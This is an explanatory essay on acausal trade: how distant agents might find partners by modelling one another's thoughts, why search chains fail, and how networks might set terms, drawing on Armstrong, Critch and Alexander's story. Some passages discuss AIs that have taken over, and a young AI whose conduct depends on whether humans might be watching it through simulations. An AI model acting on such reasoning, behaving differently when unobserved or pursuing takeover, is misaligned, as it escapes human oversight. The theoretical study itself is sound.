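In the same discussion, the commenter TsviBT asked why a powerful AI should look for the descendants of humans in particular. Suppose the ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20% chance of producing a civilisation that kept control of its AI, while humans managed this in only 0.01% of worlds. The reptiles' descendants would then control 2,000 times as many worlds. The AI could work out what humans would want more easily, because it has humans to study. But TsviBT thought that access to much more powerful partners might still be worth the extra work, and worried that AIs would try to discover what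 the dominant group wanted before considering anyone else.

Focal points favour agents that are already conspicuous. A poor and ordinary civilisation might find a famous partner by this method, but the partner has no reason to look for that civilisation individually, so the civilisation would have to benefit as a member of a class. It's also unclear how much very different minds would agree on what is conspicuous. Two people can both choose the railway station because they both know about cities and trains, but agents from different universes may not even agree on which descriptions are short.

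### Too many agents, and too many rivals

One objection is that the search is unmanageable, however ingenious the method. A reader of the 2026 discussion about the student and the apple complained that most writing on acausal trade describes two agents who can model each other in detail, when neither would know anything specific about the other. There are far more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe, and civilisations that care about an apple in a certain spot might make up one in 10^100 of them, or fewer. An agent that gave the question a matching share of its computing power would use less than one atom for one nanosecond.

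This seems right about the apple. Someone who learned about the lost civilisation from a history book has a pointer to it, but someone who imagined it does not. The objection is less convincing for common wants. An agent doesn't need to model 10^100 civilisations separately to conclude that many of them would rather survive than die out, just as an insurer doesn't need to know its customers personally.

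A second objection is that for every partner that would reward an action, we can imagine another that would reward the opposite. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same problem, since some other god might reward disbelief. The reader who imagined the apple trade gone wrong supposed that half the civilisations that cared about the spot would want it kept free of apples, and nobody could say which half was larger.

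The payment condition can include such rivals. In the earlier example, paying was worth 3 units because the partner was 30 percentage points more likely to help an agent that paid. A rival that is just as likely to exist and just as generous, but 30 points less likely to help an agent that pays, would cancel this benefit, so the agent should pay nothing. If the rival is half as likely to exist as the partner, paying is worth 1.5 units. An agent therefore doesn't need to rule out rivals, but it needs some reason to think they are less common or less interested than partners.

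Simplicity alone rarely supplies that reason, because adding "don't" to a description takes very few bits. The way agents come into being is more helpful. Greenblatt guessed that evolved creatures might control about half of all resources, that they care a great deal about not being exterminated, and that they would often give up a moderate amount of resources to save themselves or others. Evolution would produce few creatures with the opposite preference. He thought that even if evolved creatures controlled only one in a thousand of all resources, that might be enough to make sparing humans worthwhile for an AI.

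Matolcsi gives another reason, which applies to Earth in particular. Humans in other branches already want to protect Earth, and many would give up a whole galaxy to save it. He suspects that few other agents care as much about this planet, so those humans would be hard to outbid.

The AI safety researcher Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that a rival AI that has taken over could also simulate young AIs, and leave them free to pursue their own goals. A young AI would then have less reason to think that humans were watching it. If humans rarely succeed, such rivals would control far more resources than humans and could easily run more simulations. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources compared with rewarding the AIs that cooperate. An AI that values all planets equally wouldn't give up ten planets in exchange for one, whereas some humans would. This reply applies to rivals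 that want resources in general, but not to one with a special reason to care about the Earth.

### Partners that do not exist

An agent may also settle on a partner that doesn't exist, sometimes by mistake. It might have misunderstood physics, or simulated a civilisation that no real process could produce. It then gives up resources for nothing, and may never find out.

An agent can also reason correctly and still help a partner that turns out not to exist. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a universe will contain A or B. Whichever agent exists can produce 1 unit for its own values or 3 units for the other's. Before the toss, each expects 0.5 units if both would serve themselves, and 1.5 units if each would serve the other. If the toss then selects A, B will never exist, but an updateless A still produces 3 units for B's values because that was the better policy before the toss.

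One defender of these trades expects them to be normal among updateless agents. An agent that includes partners that might have existed has more deals to choose from, and some may be very attractive. The agent only has to make sure that the terms make up for the chance that the partner doesn't exist.

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni rejected this reasoning in the comments on Matolcsi's post. He cares only about the real world for its own sake, and he sees no independent reason to act as if he cared about worlds that don't exist. Dai replied that, on this view, it is puzzling why anyone would want to bind their later self, who knows more about which world is real. DiGiovanni didn't find this strange, because the later self faces different incentives. For someone who shares his view, every trade with a missing partner is a loss. Even an updateless agent can't justify a trade based on a mistake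 about which partners were possible.

### How often would networks arise?

A commenter on the universal prior grants that successful trade could happen under enough assumptions, but asks how common it would be. Some agents would have to discover the correct theory of what exists, think of coordinating with agents in other universes, want to do it, and then reason successfully about one another. If one civilisation in ten gets past each of these four stages, one in 10,000 gets past them all. If only one in a thousand gets past each stage, one in a trillion gets past them all.

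We can't learn which figure is closer from examples such as FairBot, because researchers wrote those programs to cooperate. The commenter would like someone to start with programs not chosen for the purpose, such as all the well-formed programs in a very simple language, and ask how often trading networks arise among them. Such networks might be very rare, and programs that trade with non-existent partners because of an error in their models might vastly outnumber the networks' members.

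Nobody has answered this question, and it is hard to see how an experiment could. A program short enough to find by enumeration might have to run for an immense time before it produced any agents. An observer would then have to recognise that some of those agents were trading, without any messages or deliveries to look for. Until someone finds another way to estimate the answer, an agent that has inferred a plausible partner can't tell whether it has more likely found a trader or made one of these errors.

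## Could one partner's thoughts lead to a larger network?

A distant agent interested in trade has probably thought about more than one possible partner. Another agent that can model it in enough detail could read those thoughts and use them to find more partners, instead of starting each search from scratch.

At the start of Scott Alexander's short story "The Demiurge's Older Brother", a newly built superintelligence called 9-tsiak learns that its universe is 12.8 billion years old and concludes that it is almost certainly not the first of its kind. Any older superintelligence would have an overwhelming head start, so 9-tsiak simulates the oldest one to negotiate its own surrender in advance. The simulated Elder Brother replies that it is scared too. When it first woke up, it also had every reason to think that others had come before it, so it is thinking about an older agent and negotiating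 its own surrender.

### The procedure, step by step

No published text seems to describe a general method for searching in this way. The rough steps below are a conjecture pieced together from scattered online discussions, and nobody has shown that they would work.

1. Model one partner well enough to read which agents it reasons about.
2. Extract a pointer to each of those agents.
3. Check that each pointer picks out an agent that could exist, and that this agent would respond to agents like oneself.
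4. Adopt a policy towards each agent that passes the check.
5. Model those agents in turn, and repeat.

Suppose T, from the worked example, has modelled S and finds that S often reasons about a third agent, U. S thinks U wants old stars left undisturbed wherever they are, and helps agents that leave them alone. T checks that a civilisation like U could arise under some plausible laws of physics, and that U's policy would cover T as well as S. If both are true, T leaves its own old stars alone and starts to study which other agents U thinks about.

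This could save a lot of work. Suppose that only one in 10,000 of the candidates T can think of would make a good partner, but one in ten of the agents in S's thoughts would. If S reasons about five agents, T would find half a good partner, on average, by reading S's mind. T would have to check 5,000 candidates itself to do as well, so reading S's mind is the better method as long as it takes less work than that.

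The third step is the hardest. In the worked example, an agent did best when it served itself and its partner cooperated, so agents have a reason to seem more cooperative than they are. T therefore can't rely on how cooperative U seems, and has to work out what U would actually do.

### Why reaching an agent is not enough

We can draw an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first models the second. Suppose T models S, S models U, U models V, and V models S. T can reach all three others by following the arrows. But no arrow leads back to T, so none of them would change its policy if T left its old stars alone. In the payment condition, q1 equals q0 for each of them, so T should give up nothing.

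U doesn't have to model T individually. It could have a policy towards everyone who leaves old stars alone, which amounts to an arrow from U to a class of agents that includes T. T then has to work out whether U's help depends on how that class behaves, and how much it can infer about the rest of the class from its own choice.

S, U and V are in a better position, because each can follow the arrows to the others and back to itself. They still might not trade, because an arrow means only that one agent models another, and U could model V perfectly and then ignore what it finds. The weakest condition is that T can reach an agent, and a stronger one is that the agent can also reach T. Trade becomes possible only under the strongest condition, that each agent's policy depends on the other's.

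Descriptions can also lose detail along a chain. If S knows U only as "some civilisation that likes old stars", T learns no more than that about U from S, however precisely T has modelled S. T then faces the address problem again, since countless civilisations may fit the description.

Oesterheld gives two reasons to expect many arrows to run only one way. The first is that some agents may have better evidence than others that other universes exist. In a universe with complicated laws, the idea that many universes exist may be simpler than the idea that only that one does. In a universe with very simple laws, the opposite may be true. Inhabitants of complicated universes would then often think about those of simple ones, who would rarely think about anyone outside their own universe. A partner in a simple universe might be easy to model, but its thoughts would contain few useful pointers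 to other partners.

The second reason is computing power. Oesterheld imagines Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and believes that ordinary computation can't produce it. Luca uses a supercomputer to predict what the inhabitants of computable universes want, and finds ways to provide it that use few resources. They can do nothing for him in return, since on his view their universes contain no experiences. Oesterheld still thinks Luca should help them, because this makes it more likely that other agents will help him, including some he can't help himself. If this is right, one-way help can be part of a wider pattern of cooperation. But Luca's reason for helping comes from his similarity to other agents, so he would have it even if he never read one agent's thoughts about another.

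### Modelling an agent with more computing power

In Alexander's story, a machine a few milliseconds old simulates the most powerful mind in the universe. A real agent couldn't simulate such a mind in full, because that would take more computation than the agent has. Suppose an agent can carry out 10^50 operations in total, and its partner will carry out 10^60. Even using all of its operations, the agent could simulate only one ten-billionth of its partner's thinking. If the partner thinks at a steady rate for ten billion years, the agent could simulate only the first year.

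The partner can't run a mind larger than its own either, so every mind it simulates in full is smaller than it is. If each agent spends at most a tenth of its computation on simulating any one other, the third agent simulated in a chain has at most a thousandth of the computing power of the agent that started the chain. A chain of full simulations therefore leads down an information hierarchy, towards agents that can compute less. To reach agents that can compute more, an agent has to rely on something other than full simulation.

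One alternative is abstract reasoning. Some long calculations have shortcuts. For example, a formula gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to a trillion without a trillion additions. No method shortens every calculation, and a whole mind is unlikely to have such a simple shortcut, but parts of its behaviour might. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will beat them without predicting a single move. Similarly, LessWrong's article on acausal trade suggests that it may be enough to know roughly what a distant agent values and that it is a powerful optimiser.

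Abstract reasoning about a large partner may help an agent trade with it, but doesn't necessarily reveal which other agents the partner is thinking about. Similarly, a beginner can predict that a chess grandmaster will win without knowing which opponent the grandmaster is preparing to face next. To identify another agent this way, the agent would need to show that anyone in the partner's position would think about that particular agent, perhaps because it is especially conspicuous.

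Large agents could also make themselves easier to predict. One commenter sees a 20% chance that a fifth of reality consists of 100 deterministic universes whose inhabitants come to control hypercomputers, machines far more powerful than any ordinary computer. Suppose one species there loves diplomatic rituals and wants other universes to have an ambassador of its kind. It might control its hypercomputer with a simple program so that others could prove what the hypercomputer would do. The commenter could then build the species an embassy, and the hypercomputer would run an endless simulation of happy humans in return. If that simulation is worth a fifth of everything the commenter wants, the expected gain is 1/100 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008% of the total.

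The control program is a contract in the sense used earlier, a computation simpler than the agents that follow it. It could also contain an easy-to-read list of the other agents that the species deals with. As with any contract, a reader still has to judge whether the large agent will let the program control anything. Distant agents can't inspect the other side's representative and check what authority it has, as ordinary traders can.

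A third way is to model a large agent as it was before it grew. One online commenter describes a case where a small agent commits to a bargain, a medium-sized agent models it and does its part, and the small agent then grows until it can see or work out what the other did and do its own part in return. The medium-sized agent only has to know that the commitment will survive the growth, so it doesn't need to simulate the fully grown agent.

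This may be hard to achieve. If the commitment has a 95% chance of surviving each time the small agent redesigns itself, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten redesigns and about an 8% chance of surviving fifty. The commenter adds that small agents can make very bad choices, so they should commit themselves to as little as possible. An agent that follows this advice will also leave few pointers to other agents. Its early thoughts might reveal what kind of agents it intends to trade with, but it may not yet have thought of most of the particular agents it will deal with later.

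Sometimes an agent may know a larger one's policy through a shared past. The same commenter imagines an expanding civilisation that has begun to split into regions that can no longer affect one another. In a region lost before you were born, a powerful predictor will give $1 million to charity if you burn $1,000, and only $1,000 if you don't. If you would otherwise have given your $1,000 to charity, you should burn it as long as you are more than about 0.1% confident that the predictor exists and will behave this way. Here you would know the predictor's policy from its reputation rather than from a simulation. The commenter worries about how anyone could become that confident about an agent that has no reputation with them.

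Knowing another agent's computing power doesn't solve the problem either. *Will AI Trade?* (2025), a paper on ordinary economic trade, considers almost rational agents with the same prior. They settle into a Nash equilibrium if their computing power differs slightly, but in some games they may fail to settle if it is identical. If an agent can choose to use less than its full power, it can't be predicted reliably, and an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed. A distant partner might also use less than its full power, and anyone who ranked it by capacity alone would then misjudge it.

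### Better-informed agents may not know what others know

A theorem from economics shows that an agent near the top of an information hierarchy cannot always read everyone below it. The theorem's examples include companies in which managers should have access to whatever their subordinates know, but it was not written about acausal trade.

In *Information Hierarchies*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2022) distinguish two meanings of "better informed". One agent may have more accurate information than another, meaning that anyone facing any decision would do at least as well with the first agent's information as with the second's. Or one agent may know everything the other knows, and perhaps more. The second meaning implies the first, but not the reverse. If two doctors run different tests on the same patient, one test may be more accurate, but the doctor who ran it still does not know the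 result of the other.

An earlier result guarantees that the two meanings are compatible for any two agents. If one agent's information is more accurate, it could always have got that information in a way that includes everything the other knows. Brooks and colleagues ask whether this also holds for larger groups. They draw each group as a diagram, linking each agent to those immediately above and below it in accuracy. They prove that a suitable arrangement always exists if and only if the diagram has at most one path between any two agents. Chains and branching trees meet this condition, but a diamond, in which one agent is above two others who are both above a fourth, fails because it has two paths between the top and bottom agents.

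A simplified version of their example shows what goes wrong. Four agents start 50% confident that a hidden coin shows heads. Each then gets some private information and updates its confidence. The table lists the confidence levels each agent might end up with and how often each level occurs.

| Agent | Confidence in heads after getting information |
|---|---|
| Top | 0 (40% of the time), 1/2 (20%), 1 (40%) |
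| Left | 1/6 (60%), 1 (40%) |
| Right | 0 (37.5%), 2/3 (12.5%), 5/6 (50%) |
| Bottom | 1/6 (50%), 5/6 (50%) |

Top's information is more accurate than Left's and Right's, and theirs is more accurate than Bottom's. Suppose each agent also knows everything the agents below it know. Extra information can't change an agent's confidence on average, because if the agent expected to become more confident, it should already be more confident.

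When Bottom's confidence is 1/6, Left's must average 1/6 across those cases. Left's is never lower than 1/6, so it must be exactly 1/6 in all of them. Top is certain of heads whenever Left is, and each is certain 40% of the time, so they must be certain in exactly the same cases. Top is therefore never certain of heads when Bottom's confidence is 1/6.

Reasoning from Right's confidence leads to the opposite conclusion. When Bottom's confidence is 5/6, Right's must also be 5/6, because Right's never goes higher. So Right's confidence is 2/3 only when Bottom's is 1/6. When Right's confidence is 2/3, Top's must average 2/3. But Top's is always 0, 1/2 or 1, so it must sometimes be 1. Top would then be certain of heads in some cases where we have just shown that it can't be. So the four agents can't all know what those below them know.

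Brooks and colleagues prove that the same condition applies when each agent needs to know only what the agents below it believe, not how they came to believe it. Pointer-following is closer to this case, since T needs to know which agents S has in mind but not how S first thought of them.

The theorem has limited bearing on distant agents because it only rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible set of information, and many particular diamonds cause no problem. It also concerns what agents learn from signals, not how much they can calculate. But diamonds would be common in any large network, because four agents form one whenever two of them both know more than a third and less than a fourth, and neither of the two knows more than the other. So an agent can't infer, just from having a more accurate picture of reality, that it can read everyone below it.

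### Can an agent learn anything from a mind it simulates?

It may seem odd that T could learn anything from a model of S that T built entirely from its own assumptions. When this question came up in a forum discussion of "acausal communication", one participant suggested that an agent could gain information about another universe by simulating someone who lives there and talking to them.

A critic replied that the agent has to choose which minds to simulate. If it chooses them in proportion to how likely it thinks they are, their answers will on average match what it already believes. If it chooses them in any other way, their answers will mislead it. Suppose an agent is 30% confident that a certain kind of universe exists, and it simulates an astronomer who lives in one. The astronomer will be certain that such a universe exists, having observed it. But the agent should still be 30% confident,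 because the astronomer observed that universe only because the agent chose to simulate it.

The critic also considered facts that follow from what the agent knows but that it has not yet worked out, such as the millionth digit of pi. The agent could simulate a mathematician who calculates the digit, but this would take as much work as calculating the digit directly. The critic saw no reason to call this communication with another universe.

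The first participant answered that thinking can still tell us things. We often know the rules of a process without knowing the result, and sometimes the only way to find out is to go through it step by step. An agent might also discover a simpler simulation and prove that it gives the same answers as the full one. Real agents would learn something from this because their computing power is limited, whereas an agent with unlimited computing power would already have worked out everything that followed from what it knew.

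The two positions are compatible. Reading a simulated mind can reveal consequences that the agent has not yet worked out, but it can't add an observation. In pointer-following, T could therefore discover from S's thoughts that T's own theory of reality implies the existence of U. This discovery may be surprising and important, but T should be no more confident that U exists than it is in the theory and in the calculation that derived U's existence from it.

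It also means that T can't use a distant agent's evidence. Perhaps S lives where life is common and can see a dozen civilisations through its telescopes. T can work out what S would see if T's theory were right, but not what S actually sees. If T's theory wrongly implies that life is rare, T will model S as seeing no other civilisations.

### How far the search might go

Whether one partner leads to a large network depends on how many sound pointers each agent's thoughts contain. A pointer is sound if it leads to a real agent with which trade would be possible. As a rough model, suppose every agent's thoughts contain five pointers, each to a different agent, and every pointer has the same, independent chance of being sound. Suppose also that the searcher can tell which pointers are sound and follows only those.

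If each pointer has a 0.1 chance of being sound, each agent provides half a sound pointer on average. Counting the first partner, the search then reaches an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 agents. About 59% of the time, the search ends with the first partner because none of its pointers is sound.

If the chance is 0.3, each agent provides an average of 1.5 sound pointers, and the search may never run out. Let x be the chance that it does run out. For this to happen, each of the first five pointers must either be unsound, which has a chance of 0.7, or be sound but lead to a search that itself runs out, which has a chance of 0.3x. This gives

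x = (0.7 + 0.3x)^5.

The solution is about 0.32, so the search has about a 68% chance of never running out. The table shows how sharply the result changes in between.

| Chance that a pointer is sound | Sound pointers per agent | Average number of agents reached | Chance of never running out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.19 | 0.95 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | no limit | 45% |
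| 0.3 | 1.5 | no limit | 68% |

The threshold is an average of one sound pointer per agent. Below it, the first partner usually leads to a handful of others at most. If the average is higher, the searcher has a good chance of reaching as many agents as it has the resources to model. A partner that thinks about more agents might move a search across the threshold, but a small improvement in checking pointers won't, because it doesn't create any more sound ones.

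Checking still matters a lot, because the searcher needs to know which pointers to follow. If it follows them all, it will have 3,125 candidates five steps from the first partner. If each pointer has a 0.3 chance of being sound, the searcher can expect sound chains to lead to only seven or eight of those candidates. Dividing its help equally among all of them would waste more than 99% of that help.

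The model also assumes that every pointer leads somewhere new. If all the agents think about the same five conspicuous agents, the search ends after reaching those five, even if the pointers are sound. That isn't necessarily a failure, because those five may be the centre of the network, but the searcher would learn little about how many less conspicuous members there are.

### Shared errors, invented agents and planted pointers

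The assumption that pointers are independent is probably the least realistic. T uses the same theory of reality to model S, interpret S's thoughts and check whether U could exist. If the theory is wrong, all three steps may go wrong together.

Suppose T's theory has a 25% chance of being right. If it is right, each pointer has a 0.4 chance of being sound, and if it is wrong, none is. The average chance is still 0.1, which in the first model meant that the search always ended. Now the search has about a 22% chance of never ending and about a 77% chance of finding no real agent beyond the first partner, so the average number of agents reached no longer describes a typical result.

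T can't easily tell which of these cases it is in. Even if the theory is wrong, T can extract pointers from S's thoughts, and they may pass every check T knows how to make. Finding that several partners all reason about U doesn't help much either, because T modelled them all with the same theory, and a single error in it could make them all appear to reason about U.

T may also invent agents, because it can't observe S and has to fill in many details of S's thoughts itself. T may have good reason to think that S reasons about somebody, but not that S reasons about U. Each further step relies on a model of an agent taken from another model, so the made-up part tends to grow. 9-tsiak seems aware of this in Alexander's story, since it tells Elder Brother that it is only a "generic model of potential negotiation partner".

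Other agents may also want T to follow particular pointers. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* suspects that anyone trying to interest you in one distant partner would rather you didn't think about its many rivals.

A mind that expects others to read it could do the same. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 agents S could think about would reward anyone who helps S, and that S thinks only about five of those 10. If T treats these five as a fair sample, it will conclude that nearly every agent rewards help for S, when only 1% do. Such errors may not average out as the search continues, because S can also prefer agents whose own thoughts point to others that suit S.

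T could partly protect itself by asking why S thinks about a given agent. A pointer that S would need for its own planning is more trustworthy than one that makes sense only as a message to readers. T could also look for rivals S leaves out, and start separate searches from partners with different interests. But these partners would still come from T's own theory, so the precautions protect better against deliberate selection than against shared mistakes.

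### Looking for general patterns instead

A rival proposal avoids chains. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that we should think less about individual trades and more about norms that a whole society of distant agents might share. A supporter of a similar view suggests that the set of all deals between all civilisations may have its own structure, in which simple patterns recur often and larger ones emerge from them. We can predict a lot about people on Earth by thinking about governments, cultures and economies, without simulating every person. Similarly, an agent might build one rough model of all of reality and use it to work out what sorts of deals to make.

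If such patterns exist, an agent could infer a general norm without tracing the network through its partners, much as a newcomer to a town can learn the usual price of bread without asking the baker who else he deals with. The agent wouldn't have to run any mind larger than its own, and its errors wouldn't build up from one partner to the next. It could also benefit agents that it has never identified.

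A critic of the proposal doubts that useful patterns exist for acausal trade in general, and suspects that trading with arbitrary partners requires perfectly accurate simulations of them. The supporter concedes that this could be true, since some of his best arguments for such patterns come from the physics of our own universe, and distant universes with other laws might be less orderly. A reviewer of Critch's essay points out that norms may also depend on facts about reality that we don't know yet. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason that we can't see from here, which would create a norm against them. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey acausal norms.

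Both methods rely on a theory of what exists, and a serious mistake in that theory would undermine either one. Inferring a pattern also requires knowing what large numbers of agents have in common, while following a chain requires detailed knowledge of a few. A pattern is therefore more useful for widespread wants, such as not being exterminated, and a chain is more useful for finding one unusual agent that would give a lot in return for something only we can provide.

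An agent could also combine them by following a few chains and looking for rules that most of the agents it reaches seem to share. It would have to correct for being more likely to reach agents that many others think about. Suppose 10 famous agents each appear in the thoughts of 90 others, while 900 obscure agents each appear in the thoughts of one. One of these thoughts picked at random is then equally likely to be about a famous agent or an obscure one, although only about 1% of the agents are famous. So a rule that seems almost universal along the chains might be common only among famous agents.

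In Alexander's story, Elder Brother tells 9-tsiak that it is also negotiating its surrender, to an elder brother of its own. 9-tsiak then reasons about superintelligences in general rather than simulating that third agent. It realises that every superintelligence will wake up in much the same position, and commits itself to compromise with any that have made the same commitment.

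## How would a network set its terms, and whom would it admit?

The superintelligences in Alexander's story promise only not to interfere with one another, including any that nobody has built yet. A network whose members traded would also have to settle how much each member gives, whose values it serves and who counts as a member. Distant agents can't propose terms to one another, so each would have to work out the same terms alone.

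### Agents in separate rooms

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explored these questions with a simple model in a 2017 series of eight posts on LessWrong. The model consists of a number of rooms, each of which may or may not contain an agent. An agent can act only in its own room, will never meet the others, and may not know how many rooms there are. Each agent has its own values, but it can produce something that an agent in another room wants by giving up some of what it wants itself.

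Armstrong starts with three simplifying assumptions. He assumes a finite number of rooms, because it isn't clear how to compare outcomes in an infinite universe. He calls a deal fair when both sides gain the same amount, each measured on its own scale. He also assumes that agents owe nothing to those who might have existed but don't.

### The double decrease

Suppose there are two rooms, and each agent is certain that the other exists. The more an agent has already given, the more value it loses by giving further. After giving x units, it loses value at a rate of x for each further unit its partner receives. The two agents gain most in total if each keeps giving until that rate reaches 1, which happens after 1 unit. Because the rate rises evenly from 0 to 1, each agent loses 1/2 by giving that unit. It also receives 1, so its net gain is 1/2.

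Now suppose each agent thinks the other exists with probability q. A unit of help for a partner that may not exist has an expected value of only q, so each agent stops when the rate reaches q. It loses q²/2 by giving q units and receives q units with probability q, so its expected gain is q² − q²/2, or q²/2.

| Chance that the partner exists | Each agent gives | Cost | Expected help | Expected gain |
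|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Halving the chance that a partner exists cuts the gain to a quarter. Armstrong calls this the double decrease, because the partner is less likely to exist and also gives less if it does. Treutlein's square-root example follows the same pattern. Doubts about what a partner wants, or whether it will defect, have a similar effect. Conversely, agents contribute more to a network they expect to be large.

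This would be more abrupt if an agent had to spend a fixed 0.1 to work out what others want. Trading would then be worthwhile only when q was above about 0.45. Below that, nobody would trade, and a widespread belief that few agents trade could be self-fulfilling.

The double decrease comes from uncertainty about which agents exist, so it needn't appear when agents know exactly how many partners they have. In Armstrong's model, gains are then proportional to the number of partners, so an agent with two known partners gains 1 and an agent with ten gains 5. Gains grow faster if one action can help several partners at once. If everything each agent did for one of its ten partners helped the other nine equally, each agent would gain 50 instead of 5.

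Designers could also shrink a network by building agents that refuse to trade. Armstrong suggested a way to do this for particular agents, and later wondered whether he had hindered acausal trade as a whole. A reader replied that hardly anyone was trading yet, and that understanding better what other agents might do might well increase trade.

### Unusual agents and separate networks

Armstrong points out in another LessWrong post that distant agents have only a statistical picture of one another. They might estimate how often life evolves and what it usually wants, but they can't discover that a particular agent with unusual values exists, and that agent can't tell them. Its own existence may be evidence that agents of its kind are fairly common, but only others of its kind have that evidence. It would therefore mostly trade with them, and agents with the same values have little to exchange.

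An unusual agent also has less reason to join. Armstrong imagines a population of humans who share the same values and are about to put one person in charge of everything. By coincidence, that person's way of making decisions is unrelated to everyone else's. Distant agents base their help on what they expect of humans in general, so this person's decisions don't affect that help. The person may then do best by keeping everything. The community can't exploit this loophole by deliberately choosing such a person, because the choice would no longer be an unlikely accident. If every agent is unusual enough, there may be no acausal trade at all.

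Some values are also easier to serve than others. An agent that wants as many happy lives as possible benefits from happy lives anywhere. An agent that wants high average happiness is harder to help, because extra lives may lower the average. Armstrong also describes an agent that wants a large network in which every member knows every other member's name. No distant agent can help with that, because members of a second network elsewhere would not know the names in the first.

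Conflicts between values could split the agents into several trading networks. Green staples satisfy both an agent that wants staples and an agent that wants green things. Blue staples would likewise satisfy the staple-lover and an agent that wants blue things, but the green-lover and the blue-lover would compete over the colour of every object. The staple-lover might join one network with the green-lover and another with the blue-lover. Armstrong leaves open whether agents would belong to several networks or do better in a single one. The double decrease favours large networks. Suppose a partner would certainly be in my network if there were only one, but has an even chance of being in it if there are several. Having several networks then cuts my expected gain from trading with that partner from 0.5 to 0.125.

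### Deals made before existence

The double decrease disappears if agents keep to a deal they would have made before anyone knew who would exist. In his LessWrong post on decision procedures, Armstrong pictures "waiting souls", one for each set of values, who negotiate before the universe begins. He weights each set of values by its holder's chance of existing, because equal weights would create a sudden jump. Values with a one in a trillion chance of ever having a holder would count fully, but would count for nothing if that chance fell to zero.

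Two agents with the same chance of existing get the same weight under this deal. Each gives a full unit if it exists, however unlikely the other was to exist. Suppose each has a 10% chance. Before the universe begins, each soul expects its values to gain 0.1 × 1 from the other agent and lose 0.1 × 0.5 through its own, a net gain of 0.05. An agent that already exists loses 0.5 for certain under the same deal and has a 10% chance of gaining 1 unit, an expected net loss of 0.4.

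In a separate LessWrong post, Armstrong compares the deal to insurance that always arrives too late. He accepts that an agent should take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, because agents who do so end up richer. In another puzzle, the counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays a large prize, but only to someone who would have paid on tails. Armstrong thinks an agent should commit to paying before the toss, but someone who first hears of the puzzle after the coin has landed tails has nothing to gain by paying. Similarly, someone who has just worked out that 17 × 19 is 323 gains nothing by honouring a bet they might have made while they were still unsure.

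An agent can usually commit itself early, but not before it exists. As soon as it exists, it knows that at least one agent has its values, so it can only lose from a deal with agents that don't exist.

Armstrong allows some exceptions. An agent might be unsure whether it is a simulation that someone is running before the real agent exists, in which case agreeing could benefit it. A large network might enforce the deal on its members. And if worlds without the agent also exist and it cares what happens in them, the deal is ordinary acausal trade.

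This argument won't persuade someone who thinks agents should keep to a good policy even when they no longer profit from it. Such a person can also design agents that accept the deal from the start. But the argument gives a reason to doubt that most agents would accept the deal on their own. Those that did would still need similar priors to give similar weights to the same missing agents. They would also have to decide how much effort to spend on excluding logically impossible agents.

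### One compromise for everyone

Agents who accepted the deal would in effect all share one goal, called a compromise utility function. A utility function scores each outcome by how good it is according to an agent's values. The compromise is a weighted combination of many agents' utility functions that all of them agree to pursue. Each agent does whatever scores highest on the compromise in its own region, even if none of the agents it helps can help it in return.

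Trading in pairs is simpler when there are only two agents, but it quickly becomes unmanageable as more join. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, each with its own terms to work out, whereas a single compromise among all of them needs only one set of weights. A contributor to *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that acausal trade is really about coordination, in which agents at many places and times each carry out their part of a shared policy. On this view, choosing policies updatelessly makes good use of coordination that already exists, but doesn't create it between agents who have never considered each other.

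One supporter of evidential cooperation concludes that there is a single best compromise, and that anyone who departs from it gives up gains from trade. An agent's own values should then affect its actions only slightly, because they are only one sample of the values held across the universe.

### How to set the weights

We can compare several rules by changing Armstrong's example so that one agent, Common, certainly exists and the other, Rare, has a 20% chance of existing. An agent gives up as much to help the other as before. The table gives Common's expected gain, and Rare's gain if it exists.

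| Rule | Common gives | Rare gives | Common's gain | Rare's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal before existence, weighted by chance of existing | 0.2 | 5 | 0.98 | −12.3 |
| Equal weights for agents that exist | 0.2 | 1 | 0.18 | −0.3 |
| Equal gains | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.058 | 0.171 |

Under the deal made before existence, Rare must give an enormous amount, because its losses get little weight when it probably won't exist to suffer them. Even under a rule that counts only existing agents, and counts them equally, Rare gives five times what it receives and would be better off alone. Armstrong notes that some agents may join a network only if they gain from it. Such agents use not trading as their baseline, and their refusals make the double decrease worse.

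Both of the other rules leave Rare better off. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains. Here, moving from equal gains to the Nash solution reduces Common's gain by about a third and doubles Rare's.

Equalizing gains has another problem, because utility has no natural unit. If Rare measured its gains in units half the size, its numbers would double, and a rule that made the two agents' numbers equal would leave it with less. The change of units wouldn't affect the Nash solution. But that solution depends on what happens if bargaining fails, so an agent might try to improve its terms by threatening something worse than no trade.

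A network could also handle differences in units by dividing each agent's utilities by their spread, so that no agent gains influence merely by using larger numbers.

| Plan | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gardens | 10 | 0 |
| Gardens and libraries | 7 | 800 |
| Libraries | 0 | 1,000 |

Adding the scores favours libraries, because Y uses bigger numbers. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is about 4.2 for X and 432 for Y. Dividing each set of scores by its standard deviation before adding them favours the mixed plan, with a total of 3.5, compared with 2.4 for gardens and 2.3 for libraries.

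The result depends on which plans the agents include. If they add a fourth plan that neither would ever choose, which X scores at −1,000 and Y at 0, the spread of X's scores becomes about a hundred times larger. X's preferences among the original three plans then barely count, and libraries win again. Agents who can't communicate would need to have the same list of plans in mind.

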